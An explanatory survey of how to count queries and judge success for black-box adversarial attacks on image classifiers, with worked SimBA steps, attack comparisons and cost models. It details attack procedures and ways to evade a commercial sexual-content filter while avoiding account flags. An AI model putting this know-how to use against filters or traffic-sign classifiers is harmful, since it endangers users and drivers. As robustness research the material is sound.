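# Measuring the query efficiency of black-box adversarial attacks: metrics, fair comparison and the GTSRB traffic sign dataset

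## Black-box attacks and why their queries are counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can only send it images and use the outputs to choose the next change. Each image sent, together with the output returned, is one query.

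*SoK*, a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), found 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. Papers that propose such attacks usually report how often the attack succeeds and, if it uses queries, how many. Most of the query counts below come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A smaller body of work covers attacks on traffic sign classifiers, where a wrong label could mislead an automated car.

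### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distance

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, 150,528 in all, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. If a traffic sign classifier gives 0.90 to "stop", 0.07 to "yield" and 0.03 to all other classes combined, its predicted label is "stop".

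*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition of an adversarial example that most of the field shares. If the classifier labels an image x correctly, an altered image x̂ is an adversarial example when the classifier's top class for x̂ is wrong, the distance between x̂ and x is at most ε, and every value in x̂ is between 0 and 1, so that x̂ is a valid image. The perturbation limit ε is a proxy for the requirement that a person should hardly notice the change.

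The limit requires a measure of distance, usually the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

A grey image has three pixels with the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. One attack adds 0.05 to the first pixel only, so its L2 and L-infinity distances are both 0.05. A second attack adds 0.04 to all three pixels, so its L-infinity distance is 0.04 and its L2 distance is √(3 × 0.04²), about 0.069. An L-infinity limit of 0.04 therefore allows only the second attack, while an L2 limit of 0.05 allows only the first.

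The two measures differ much more on full-size images. Changing each of an image's 150,528 numbers by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 19. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues set their limits at 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2, so a change that just satisfies the first limit can have an L2 distance almost four times the second. Query counts obtained under different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

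The number of queries also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal is harder and normally takes more queries.

### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the class probabilities change as each pixel value changes. A black-box attacker must work without the gradient, and how hard this is depends on what the victim model returns.

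A score-based attack uses the class probabilities. Suppose a small change to the stop sign lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.90 to 0.89. The label stays the same, but the attacker has learned that this change helps.

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, uses only the predicted label. The attacker now learns nothing from the same change, because the label is "stop" both before and after it. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) points out that useful information exists only around the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. Commercial services have offered both kinds of access and some in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) described Google Cloud Vision as returning scores for only a few top classes, and Google Photos as returning labels without scores.

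A transfer attack avoids the search on the victim altogether. The attacker owns a second classifier, the surrogate model, builds the adversarial example on it with white-box methods and then tries the result on the victim. This often works because classifiers that do the same task tend to make related mistakes, but it depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. Some attacks are hybrids that use a surrogate to choose better queries. (Suya and colleagues classify threat models more finely, by the attacker's data as well as by the model's answers.)

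Papers define "black-box" differently. Chen and Gu use it only for attacks that use scores and treat hard-label attacks as a separate category. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) counts score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks as black-box, which is now the more common usage.

### SimBA step by step

The Simple Black-box Attack, SimBA, is a score-based attack short enough to follow by hand. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, needed fewer than 20 lines of code for it. The attacker first fixes a set of directions in which to change the image and a step size s. (The paper writes the step size as ε, the letter that elsewhere stands for the perturbation limit.) In the simplest version each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The untargeted attack then runs as follows:

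1. Query the unaltered image and note the probability of the true class.
2. Pick a direction at random from those not yet used.
3. Add a step of size s in that direction and query the result. If the true-class probability fell, keep the step and go to 5.
4. Otherwise subtract the step instead and query again. If the probability fell, keep this step; if not, drop the direction and leave the image as it was.
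5. Stop if the predicted label is now wrong or the query budget is used up. Otherwise return to 2.

For a targeted attack the attacker keeps steps that raise the probability of the chosen wrong class.

An iteration thus costs one query when adding works and two when it does not. With invented probabilities, the start of a run might look like this:

| Iteration | Probability after adding | Probability after subtracting | Result | Queries | Total |
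|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | true class at 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | not tried | keep the addition | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | keep the subtraction | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | drop the direction | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.79 | not tried | keep the addition | 1 | 7 |

If adding the direction works in a share a of the iterations, an iteration takes 2 − a queries on average. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, which would mean that adding works 50 to 60% of the time. Their query figure looks low for the single-pixel version, because only 73% of pixel directions in their ImageNet test lowered the true-class probability when added or subtracted. If adding worked for half of those directions and subtracting for the other half, an iteration would take about 1.6 queries and a kept step about 2.2.

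The other version, SimBA-DCT, changes the image along smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. For 98% of these patterns, either adding or subtracting the pattern helped the attack. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with wave patterns. The median targeted attack with single pixels took 7,038.

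Because the directions are all at right angles to one another, the L2 distance from the original after T kept steps of size s is s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the image reaches an L2 distance of 5 after 625 kept steps, while doubling the step size reduces this to about 156. An attacker can therefore save queries by accepting a more visible change. Guo and colleagues warn that a lower success rate can also make a query count look better than it is.

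SimBA's simplicity limits it. Each step is small, and the attack can never undo a poor one because no later direction overlaps an earlier one, as Andriushchenko and colleagues observe. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) also describes the search as slow to converge, and a modified SimBA for traffic signs is designed to shorten it.

### Five other standard attacks

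*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists SimBA, NES and Square Attack as score-based attacks, and Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS as decision-based attacks.

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. It queries the model with random noise added to the image, then with the opposite noise, and averages many such pairs, weighting each noise pattern by the probability the model returns. It then moves the image along the estimated gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that estimating a single gradient by nudging every colour value up and down in turn would take 536,406 queries for a 299-by-299 colour image. Their own attack avoids this by updating small batches of values. With NES, Ilyas and colleagues completed targeted attacks on ImageNet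 in a median of 11,550 queries.

Square Attack uses random changes instead of estimating a gradient. In its L-infinity form, it first covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then recolours randomly placed squares, using one query for each and keeping those that bring the classifier closer to a wrong label. Nearly every pixel is at the perturbation limit from the first query on. Against VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successes.

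Boundary Attack works in the opposite direction from SimBA. The untargeted version starts from random noise that the victim model mislabels and moves towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Because it starts with a misclassified image, it uses its queries to make the change smaller, and a query count for it must state the distance from the original at which counting stops.

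HopSkipJump also starts from a mislabelled image. In each round it finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between that image and the original. It then queries random points nearby to see which side of the boundary they fall on, and uses the results to estimate which way to step.

RayS, built for the L-infinity norm, gives every number in the image a plus or minus sign and searches for the pattern of signs along which the decision boundary is nearest. It flips the signs of one block at a time, then uses a single query to check whether the new pattern fools the classifier at the best distance found so far. If it doesn't, RayS drops the pattern without using more queries to measure its distance to the boundary.

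### Why researchers count queries

Fees are the most concrete reason to count queries. Guo and colleagues cite a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for Google's service in 2019. At that rate, an attack that uses 100,000 queries on one photograph costs $150, while SimBA's average of 1,665 queries costs about $2.50. They compared SimBA with only one other attack on the Google service because the rest would have been too expensive to run.

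Services also limit how fast a customer can send images. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions a limit of 1,800 requests a minute at Google, though that figure is now old. At that rate, 100,000 queries take close to an hour and 1,752 take about a minute. The same paper notes that an operator can treat a burst of nearly identical images as a sign of fraud and block the sender. An attacker who holds a device with the model locked inside it may be able to query it without these limits.

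Counting queries also has a practical advantage over measuring running time, because the count does not depend on the computer or on how well the code was written. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) counted calls to the model for this reason in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that introduced Boundary Attack.

### How the counts fell

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries and that later decision-based attacks cut this number by one to three orders of magnitude. The figures below are historical, from papers published between 2017 and 2023, and all are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier.

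| Attack | Answer used | Queries | Distance from the original | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | label | 1,200,000 (mean) | run until it stopped improving | Brendel and colleagues |
| Boundary | label | 123,407 (mean) | L2, 5.98 on average | Guo and colleagues, from another team's rerun |
| SimBA | probabilities | 1,665 (mean) | L2, 3.98 on average | Guo and colleagues |
| Square | probabilities | 73 (mean) | L-infinity, at most 0.05 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
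| Boundary | label | 4,555 (median) | L2, median of 10 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | label | 1,752 (median) | L2, median of 10 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | label | 3,591 (median) | L-infinity, median of 8/255 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| RayS | label | 328 (median) | L-infinity, median of 8/255 | Debenedetti and colleagues |

Boundary Attack appears three times, and its highest query count is more than 260 times its lowest. Much of that gap must come from where each team stopped the attack, since Brendel and colleagues noted that reaching a barely visible change takes far fewer queries than reaching full convergence. The fall from 1.2 million to 328 queries therefore reflects looser stopping points and a change of norm as well as better algorithms.

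Rows from a single study are safer to compare, and they show progress that is real but much smaller than the headline numbers suggest. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed about 2.6 times fewer queries than Boundary Attack at the same L2 distance, and RayS needed about 11 times fewer than HopSkipJump at the same L-infinity distance.

Zheng and colleagues later benchmarked 59 attacks from 2017 to 2023, and none of these six came first. CISA performed best among the decision-based attacks, and MCG among the score-based ones. The older attacks are still used for comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, describes SimBA as a strong baseline.

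## What counts as one query, and what a query costs

Papers differ in where they start and stop counting queries. Strictly defined, the query count for one image is the number of inputs that the attacker sends to the victim model, and receives answers to, for the attack on that image. A batch of 50 images counts as 50 queries, even if the victim model processes them together, and the same image sent twice counts as two. When the victim model's answers vary at random, the case that *PopSkipJump* (2021) deals with, each repeat brings new information.

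### Queries that researchers include or leave out

SimBA first queries the clean image, but Square Attack never does. In Square Attack's pseudocode, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the counter starts at 1 with the striped image. If the first change fools the classifier, SimBA's count is 2 and Square Attack's is 1. One extra query barely changes a mean of 1,665, but it raises a median of 1 to 2.

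Researchers normally attack only images that the victim model labels correctly, and finding those takes queries as well. Debenedetti and colleagues skip every image that their ResNet-50 gets wrong. The model is right on 76.13% of the validation images, so finding 500 usable ones takes about 657 queries, or 1.3 for each. An attacker who cannot inspect the model has to make these queries too, though they are few.

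A decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump also needs a mislabelled image to start from. If the attacker tries random noise until the victim model gives a wrong label, every try is a query. A photograph of some other object usually works on the first try, though the attacker still needs one query to confirm its label.

Many attacks make random choices, so an attacker can rerun a failed attack with a new random seed. Suppose an attack fails twice, using its full budget of 1,000 queries each time, and succeeds on the third run after 200. The attacker has used 2,200 queries, but a reported count of 200 includes only the successful run. Researchers make the same error when they run several seeds and keep only the best one for each image.

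Queries spent on tuning are harder to spot in a published count. Square Attack has one free setting, the share of the image that its first squares cover. The attack averages 73 queries per image on ResNet-50, so trying five values on 100 images would take 36,500 queries. If researchers do this on the model they later attack, those queries belong in the attack's total. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did their tuning on a model they had trained themselves, which limited the number of queries to a commercial service.

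The final check causes the most confusion with transfer attacks. SimBA and Square Attack stop when the victim model returns a wrong label, so their counts already include the query that proves success. A transfer attack prepares its image without querying the victim model, but the attacker must send the image to find out whether it works. Debenedetti and colleagues write that transfer attacks make no queries, though under the strict definition a transfer attack with one attempt has a count of 1, provided the victim model returns an answer.

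The image an attack saves may also differ from the last one it tested. Real services take images with 256 levels per colour, so the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.0039, while RayS by default measures distances to within 0.001. Rounding the result to a valid file can undo the attack, so checking the rounded image takes another query.

### Iterations, gradient steps and queries

Some papers report query use or set limits in iterations, but the number of queries per iteration varies. Square Attack uses one query per iteration, and SimBA uses one or two. Guo and colleagues stopped untargeted SimBA runs after 10,000 iterations and targeted runs after 30,000, which allows up to 20,000 and 60,000 queries respectively. Square Attack can make only 10,000 queries in 10,000 iterations, so an equal iteration limit can give SimBA twice the query budget.

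The number of queries per gradient step varies even more. If NES averages 50 pairs of noise patterns to estimate a gradient, one step takes 100 queries. A transfer attack computes its gradient steps on the surrogate, so they use no queries.

In decision-based attacks, the queries that are easy to overlook are usually those used to find the decision boundary. The OPT attack, from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), repeatedly measures the distance from the original image to the boundary in a given direction. It starts at the previous distance and moves out or in by 1% at a time until the label changes, then halves the remaining gap until it is small enough.

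Suppose the previous distance was 5, the boundary now lies at 5.12 and the attacker wants to locate it to within 0.001. OPT queries at 5, 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15, where the label changes. Eight halvings, at one query each, then shrink the gap from 0.15 to below 0.001, so finding one distance takes 12 queries. With the boundary at 5.6, the same procedure takes 23 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives about 20 queries as typical for a precision of 0.001.

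*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces most of these measurements with single queries, each of which checks only whether a new direction fools the victim model at the current distance. Each result is less precise, but the attacker can collect many more of them with the same number of queries. After 4,000 queries each, Sign-OPT's adversarial images were closer to the originals than OPT's in all three of the paper's test settings. In one of them, the average L2 distance was 1.54 for Sign-OPT and 3.65 for OPT.

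Debenedetti and colleagues break down one iteration of each of five decision-based attacks into single queries and distance measurements. In the table below, n is the number of random points or directions an attack tries to learn the shape of the boundary, and m is the number of step sizes it tries. The last column uses 20 queries per distance measurement and invented values of n = 100 and m = 3.

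| Attack | One iteration | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | n + 1 single queries | 101 |
| OPT | n + m + 1 distances | 2,080 |
| Sign-OPT | n single queries and m + 1 distances | 180 |
| HopSkipJump | n single queries and 2 distances | 140 |
| RayS | 1 single query, then 1 distance if the query succeeds | 1 or 21 |

An iteration of OPT thus uses about 15 times as many queries as one of HopSkipJump, and up to 2,080 times as many as one of RayS. A graph of success against iterations would be almost useless for judging which of them needs the fewest queries.

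A better search would most help attacks that spend most of their queries measuring distance. In tests on ImageNet, distance measurements accounted for 98% of OPT's queries and 64% of RayS's, but only 7 to 8% of HopSkipJump's. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports reducing the number of queries needed to compare two directions from 20 to about 13. The same proportional saving on every distance measurement would lower OPT's total by about a third and HopSkipJump's by less than 3%.

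### Set-up queries

Some attackers query the victim model before they attack any particular image. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate model this way against a classifier of handwritten digits at MetaMind, a company that let customers train models online. The service returned only labels. The attack ran as follows:

1. Write 100 digits by hand and send them to the victim model for labels.
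2. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
3. Make an altered copy of each image, changed in the direction in which the surrogate's output varies most.
4. Send the copies for labels, add them to the set and train again.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries. Six rounds from 100 images took 6,400. (This holds only if the attacker keeps the old labels. Sending the whole set again in every round would take 12,700.)

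To compare such an attack with one that needs no preparation, the set-up queries have to be spread over the images attacked:

cost per image = Q_setup / N + mean queries per image

N is the number of images that the attacker then attacks with the same surrogate. Each image needs one further query for the attempt itself. With N = 10, the attacker uses an average of 6,400/10 + 1 = 641 queries per image. With N = 10,000, the average is 6,400/10,000 + 1 = 1.64.

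Papernot and colleagues tried 10,000 images, so 1.64 queries per image is correct for their experiment. Someone who wants to alter a single image would need 6,401 queries. Compared with an attack that needs no set-up and averages 200 queries per image, the surrogate uses fewer queries in total once there are at least 33 images.

The success rate and the query count have to come from the same surrogate. The paper's best-known result is that the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, but the surrogate used for that result started from 150 images, for which the formula gives 9,600 queries. The surrogate with 6,400 queries reached 78.72%.

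The same team also attacked a digit classifier on Amazon's machine learning service, using three set-ups of different sizes. The 2,000-query version stops the doubling after three rounds and adds 400 images in each later round, so it takes 800 + 3 × 400 queries. It also varies how the attacker alters the images. The query counts per image below are calculated from the formula, counting one query per attempt.

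| Set-up queries | Altered images misclassified | Cost per image, N = 10 | Cost per image, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 81 | 1.08 |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 201 | 1.20 |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 641 | 1.64 |

Increasing the set-up queries from 2,000 to 6,400 gains about one percentage point. The extra 4,400 queries work out to 440 per image for 10 images, but less than half a query per image for 10,000.

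The number of set-up queries grows quickly as tasks get harder. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic sign classifier, they started with 500 or 1,000 images. Doubling those six times would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. Suya and colleagues mention a technique for copying a model that needs at least 4 million queries on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Spread over 10,000 images, that is at least 400 queries per image.

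Queries used for tuning on the victim model should also count toward Q_setup. In the Square Attack example, spreading the 36,500 tuning queries over 1,000 images adds 36.5 queries per image to a mean of 73. Since N depends on the attacker, not the attack, researchers should report Q_setup and the mean separately so readers can use their own N.

### When some queries cost more than others

A plain count gives every query the same weight. This suits a service that charges a fixed fee per image, but it suits a content filter poorly because a blocked image can get the sender's account suspended.

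Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the victim model puts it in a class that the system filters out. Only the model's label matters. A harmless picture of a puppy is flagged if the filter blocks it, and a successful adversarial example is not, whatever it shows. They propose this cost:

cost = Q_total × c0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Every query costs c0, for things such as fees and bandwidth, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so the tests used each image's true class as the forbidden one. A flagged query is therefore one that did not fool the classifier. The table gives the medians from these tests for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, at a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255.

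| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| L2 | Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Both counts rank these attacks in the same order, but the gaps between attacks differ. Under the L-infinity norm, RayS's lead over HopSkipJump shrinks from a factor of 11 to a factor of 7. Boundary Attack needs less than half as many queries as OPT but has only 23% fewer flagged queries.

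The order does reverse in another experiment, in which Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual content with RayS and with a variant they had designed to draw fewer flags. RayS used fewer queries in total (225, against 311 for the variant), but more of them were flagged (172 against 79). Under the cost formula, the variant has the lower cost when c_flagged is more than about 0.92 times c0.

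Score-based attacks look worse under this measure. An untargeted SimBA run starts from the original image and stops at the first wrong label, so under the ImageNet convention every query except the last is flagged. SimBA's median of 944 queries would then include 943 flagged ones, close to the 953 of HopSkipJump, which uses almost twice as many queries in total. (The two medians come from different studies and different distances, so they illustrate the effect and do not rank the attacks.)

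The cost of a flagged query is mostly guesswork. Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of Facebook and Twitter to estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The commercial detector they tested charged the same for every image. A traffic sign classifier has no forbidden class, so labelling a picture of a stop sign "stop" would not raise suspicion. For such a model, the total number of queries is a more natural measure than the number of flagged ones, unless the operator watches for suspicious queries in some other way.

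In *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (ICLR 2026), Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli object to the opposite simplification, counting only flagged queries. An earlier version, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), gives the example of an attack that aims only to avoid flags and can make about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a social network allows each account 2,400 posts a day and suspends it after ten violations, the 100 flagged posts would get 10 accounts suspended, but the million ordinary posts would use up the daily limits of more than 400 accounts.

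Debenedetti and colleagues express the cost as a single ratio, c* = 1 + c_flagged/c0, where an ordinary query costs 1 and a flagged one costs c*. Counting all queries equally means c* = 1, and counting only flagged queries means c* is infinite. At c* = 2, the lowest ratio they tested, RayS would cost 397 on the commercial detector and its variant would cost 390, so even this mild asymmetry changes which attack has the lower cost.

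Salmani and colleagues adapted four decision-based attacks to take c* into account and tested them on 500 ImageNet images. At the same total cost, the adapted attacks reduced perturbation size by up to 40%. The gains were small at ratios of 2 and 5 and large at 100 and 1,000.

Their results for the unadapted attacks also show that the effect of the cost ratio is hard to isolate. On one victim model at c* = 2, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 2.24, ahead of two other decision-based attacks, GeoDA at 2.80 and SurFree at 4.09. At c* = 1,000 it came last, with 23.72 against 10.80 for GeoDA and 17.49 for SurFree. But the total budget also changed, from 10,000 to 250,000 cost units. If half of the queries are flagged, these budgets allow roughly 6,700 and 500 queries. HopSkipJump may have fallen behind because it had too few queries to make progress, regardless of the cost ratio.

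For these reasons, Debenedetti and colleagues are right to recommend reporting both Q_total and Q_flagged. Readers can then work out an attack's cost for any set of query prices, which a single weighted score would not allow.

### Local computing time

An attacker also spends computing time between queries, and sometimes this is a greater burden than the queries themselves. If the victim model runs inside a locked device that the attacker owns, queries may be almost free. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks by local running time in this case and report it alongside the query count in others.

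They tested this on BayesOpt and RayS, two decision-based attacks, against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of all the answers so far, while RayS does very little computation. BayesOpt succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded much more often given the same local running time. BayesOpt slows down as it runs because its model includes a table relating every past query to every other one, which has a million entries after 1,000 queries.

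An attack that uses fewer queries does not always take more time. When the victim model returned probabilities, Square Attack used fewer queries and less time than the score-based version of BayesOpt.

Transfer attacks consume almost nothing except local computing time. Researchers usually compare them after an equal number of iterations on the surrogate, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues consider this unfair because one attack's iterations can take much longer than another's. In their tests, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images.

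Training a surrogate also takes local time. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that counting the queries a surrogate saves leaves out the computation needed to train it, which is especially heavy for ImageNet.

The main objection to running time is that it depends on hardware. To illustrate, suppose attack A needs 300 queries and 60 seconds of local computation, while attack B needs 1,500 queries and 2 seconds of local computation. The victim model answers 30 queries a second.

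| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Time for queries | 10 s | 50 s |
| Local time | 60 s | 2 s |
| Total | 70 s | 52 s |
| Total on a computer twice as fast | 40 s | 51 s |

Attack B is faster on the old computer, but attack A is faster on the new one, even though neither attack has changed. A slower victim model would also make attack A faster relative to attack B, because attack A makes fewer queries.

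Running time depends on code quality as much as on hardware, so a poor implementation can make a good algorithm look slow. Suya and colleagues wanted to include another attack based on Bayesian optimisation, but left it out because its published code ran extremely slowly and did not succeed.

Suya and colleagues accept that running time is hard to standardise across machines. They ran all their attacks on one server with a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, one experiment at a time, and kept the batches small enough for every attack to fit in the card's memory. Their times can therefore be compared with one another, but not with times from another laboratory. Even the order of the attacks could change on a card with more memory, where some could process larger batches. Running time is useful as a second figure when one team has run all the attacks on one machine and states the hardware and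 batch size, but the query count is better for comparing results across papers.

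## What counts as a successful attack

A success rate is the share of a stated set of images on which an attack succeeds within a stated distance and number of queries:

success rate = images fooled within distance ε and B queries / images in the test set

The numerator of the success rate depends on the attacker's goal, the norm, the perturbation limit ε and the query budget B. The denominator depends on which images the researchers include. Changing any of these five choices can change the rate even if the attack stays the same.

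### How each choice moves the rate

Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because with 10,000 most targeted attacks would not have fooled the victim model on even one image. Papers also differ in how they choose the target class. Guo and colleagues picked it at random, while Zheng and colleagues ranked the classes by the victim model's output and took the middle one. The class that the victim model ranks second would usually be an easier target.

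The test for success can vary between papers. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) introduces ECLIPSE, a targeted attack that stops only when the target class has a probability above 0.5. This is stricter than the test most papers use, because a target class can already be the top class at 0.40.

A perturbation limit is hard to interpret without its norm, and the size of the limit matters as much as the norm. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% at an L-infinity limit of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

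Changing the query budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the targeted tests by Guo and colleagues, the median was 4,854 queries for SimBA-DCT and 7,038 for single-pixel SimBA, so SimBA-DCT would have ranked higher with a budget of 5,000. With 60,000 queries, single-pixel SimBA succeeded on every image, while SimBA-DCT failed on about 2.5%.

If a paper leaves out any of the five choices, readers cannot tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better attack or an easier test. They also need to know the victim model. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) gave Square Attack 500 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.25. It succeeded on 98% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50 but only 26% against ViT-B, a transformer classifier.

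### Fixed limits and shrinking changes

Square Attack and NES search within a fixed limit on the size of the change to an image, and they fail if they find no adversarial example before the query budget runs out. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start with a misclassified image and reduce its difference from the original. If no limit applies to that difference, their success rate is 100% once they have found a starting image.

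Chistyakova and Pautov report such rates for attacks that use only labels, including their own attack, CAC, which trains a surrogate. The table shows their results for attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L-infinity distance | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | 100% | 488 | 0.153 | 35.1 |
| GeoDA | 100% | 525 | 0.180 | 49.7 |
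| HopSkipJump, L-infinity version | 100% | 500 | 0.361 | 73.3 |
| HopSkipJump, L2 version | 100% | 500 | 0.539 | 48.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 100% | 548 | 0.551 | 48.0 |

These attacks differ little in success rate and query count, so the comparison depends on distance. Chistyakova and Pautov include an L-infinity limit in their definition of an adversarial example, and they start CAC's search with a radius of 0.125. But the 100% success rates cannot have been measured against a limit of 0.125, because every mean L-infinity distance in the table exceeds it.

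### Distortion against queries

Researchers can still calculate a proper success rate for an attack that shrinks the perturbation. After each query, they record the smallest distance the attack has reached so far, and they apply the distance limit afterwards. The table below uses invented L2 distances for five images.

| | After 100 queries | After 500 queries | After 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
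| Image A | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Image B | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Image C | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Image D | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Image E | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Median distance | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Success rate at a limit of 10 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate at a limit of 5 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A distortion-query curve plots the median distance against the number of queries. Each point also implies a minimum success rate. For example, a median of 9 after 500 queries means that at least half of the images would count as successes with a distance limit of 9 and a budget of 500 queries.

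An attack with a fixed limit can go on the same graph. Suppose a score-based attack with an L2 limit of 5 needs 400 queries to fool three of five images. Its point is at 400 queries and a distance of 5, below the other attack's curve, which is still at 9 after 500 queries. To draw a whole curve, researchers must rerun the attack at several limits. A single run of Square Attack gives only one point because the attack uses all the change it is allowed.

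The example above shows that a perturbation limit can apply to decision-based attacks, although Zheng and colleagues write that it no longer does and plot mean squared error against queries instead. A curve is fairest when it uses the norm that the attack was built to reduce. Mean squared error is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, so it puts RayS, which was built for the L-infinity norm, at a disadvantage.

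In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) plot median L2 distance for up to 30,000 queries on 200 correctly classified images. Against two ResNet classifiers, Triangle Attack had the lowest median distance up to about 3,000 queries, and their own attack, DACES, had the lowest after that.

They also reduce each curve to the area under it, where a smaller area is better. On ResNet-50, the area is 107,729 for DACES and 191,133 for Triangle Attack. Dividing by 30,000 queries gives an average distance of about 3.6 for DACES and 6.4 for Triangle Attack. An attacker with only 1,000 queries should still choose Triangle Attack, but the range where it leads is a tenth of the curve and has little effect on the area. The full curve is therefore more useful than the area alone.

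### Images that the victim model already gets wrong

Suppose an attack fools 90% of correctly classified images and needs 100 queries for each. If researchers also test it on images that the victim model already mislabels, and count those as successes at zero queries, the results depend on the victim model's accuracy. The table shows the results for 1,000 images and three victim models.

| | 96% accurate | 76% accurate | 43% accurate |
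|---|---|---|---|
| Already mislabelled, 0 queries each | 40 | 240 | 570 |
| Fooled by the attack, 100 queries each | 864 | 684 | 387 |
| Attack failed | 96 | 76 | 43 |
| Reported success rate | 90.4% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Reported mean queries per success | 96 | 74 | 40 |
| Reported median queries per success | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The attack performs equally well in all three columns, yet it seems to work best on the least accurate model. This problem matters most for defended models. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a model harder to fool, often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Zheng and colleagues list one adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 43.46% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the standard version. Counting a defended model's existing errors as successful attacks could make it look easier to attack than an undefended one.

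If a paper reports the victim model's accuracy a on the same images, readers can correct an inflated success rate S:

corrected rate = (S − (1 − a)) / a

For the 76% model, this gives (0.924 − 0.24) / 0.76 = 0.90. The opposite mistake is to keep the mislabelled images in the denominator and count them as failures, which would lower the three rates to 86.4%, 68.4% and 38.7%.

The inflated rate is useful to a defender because it measures how often the model would be wrong if someone attacked every image. To measure the attack itself, researchers should leave out the mislabelled images, as Guo and colleagues did.

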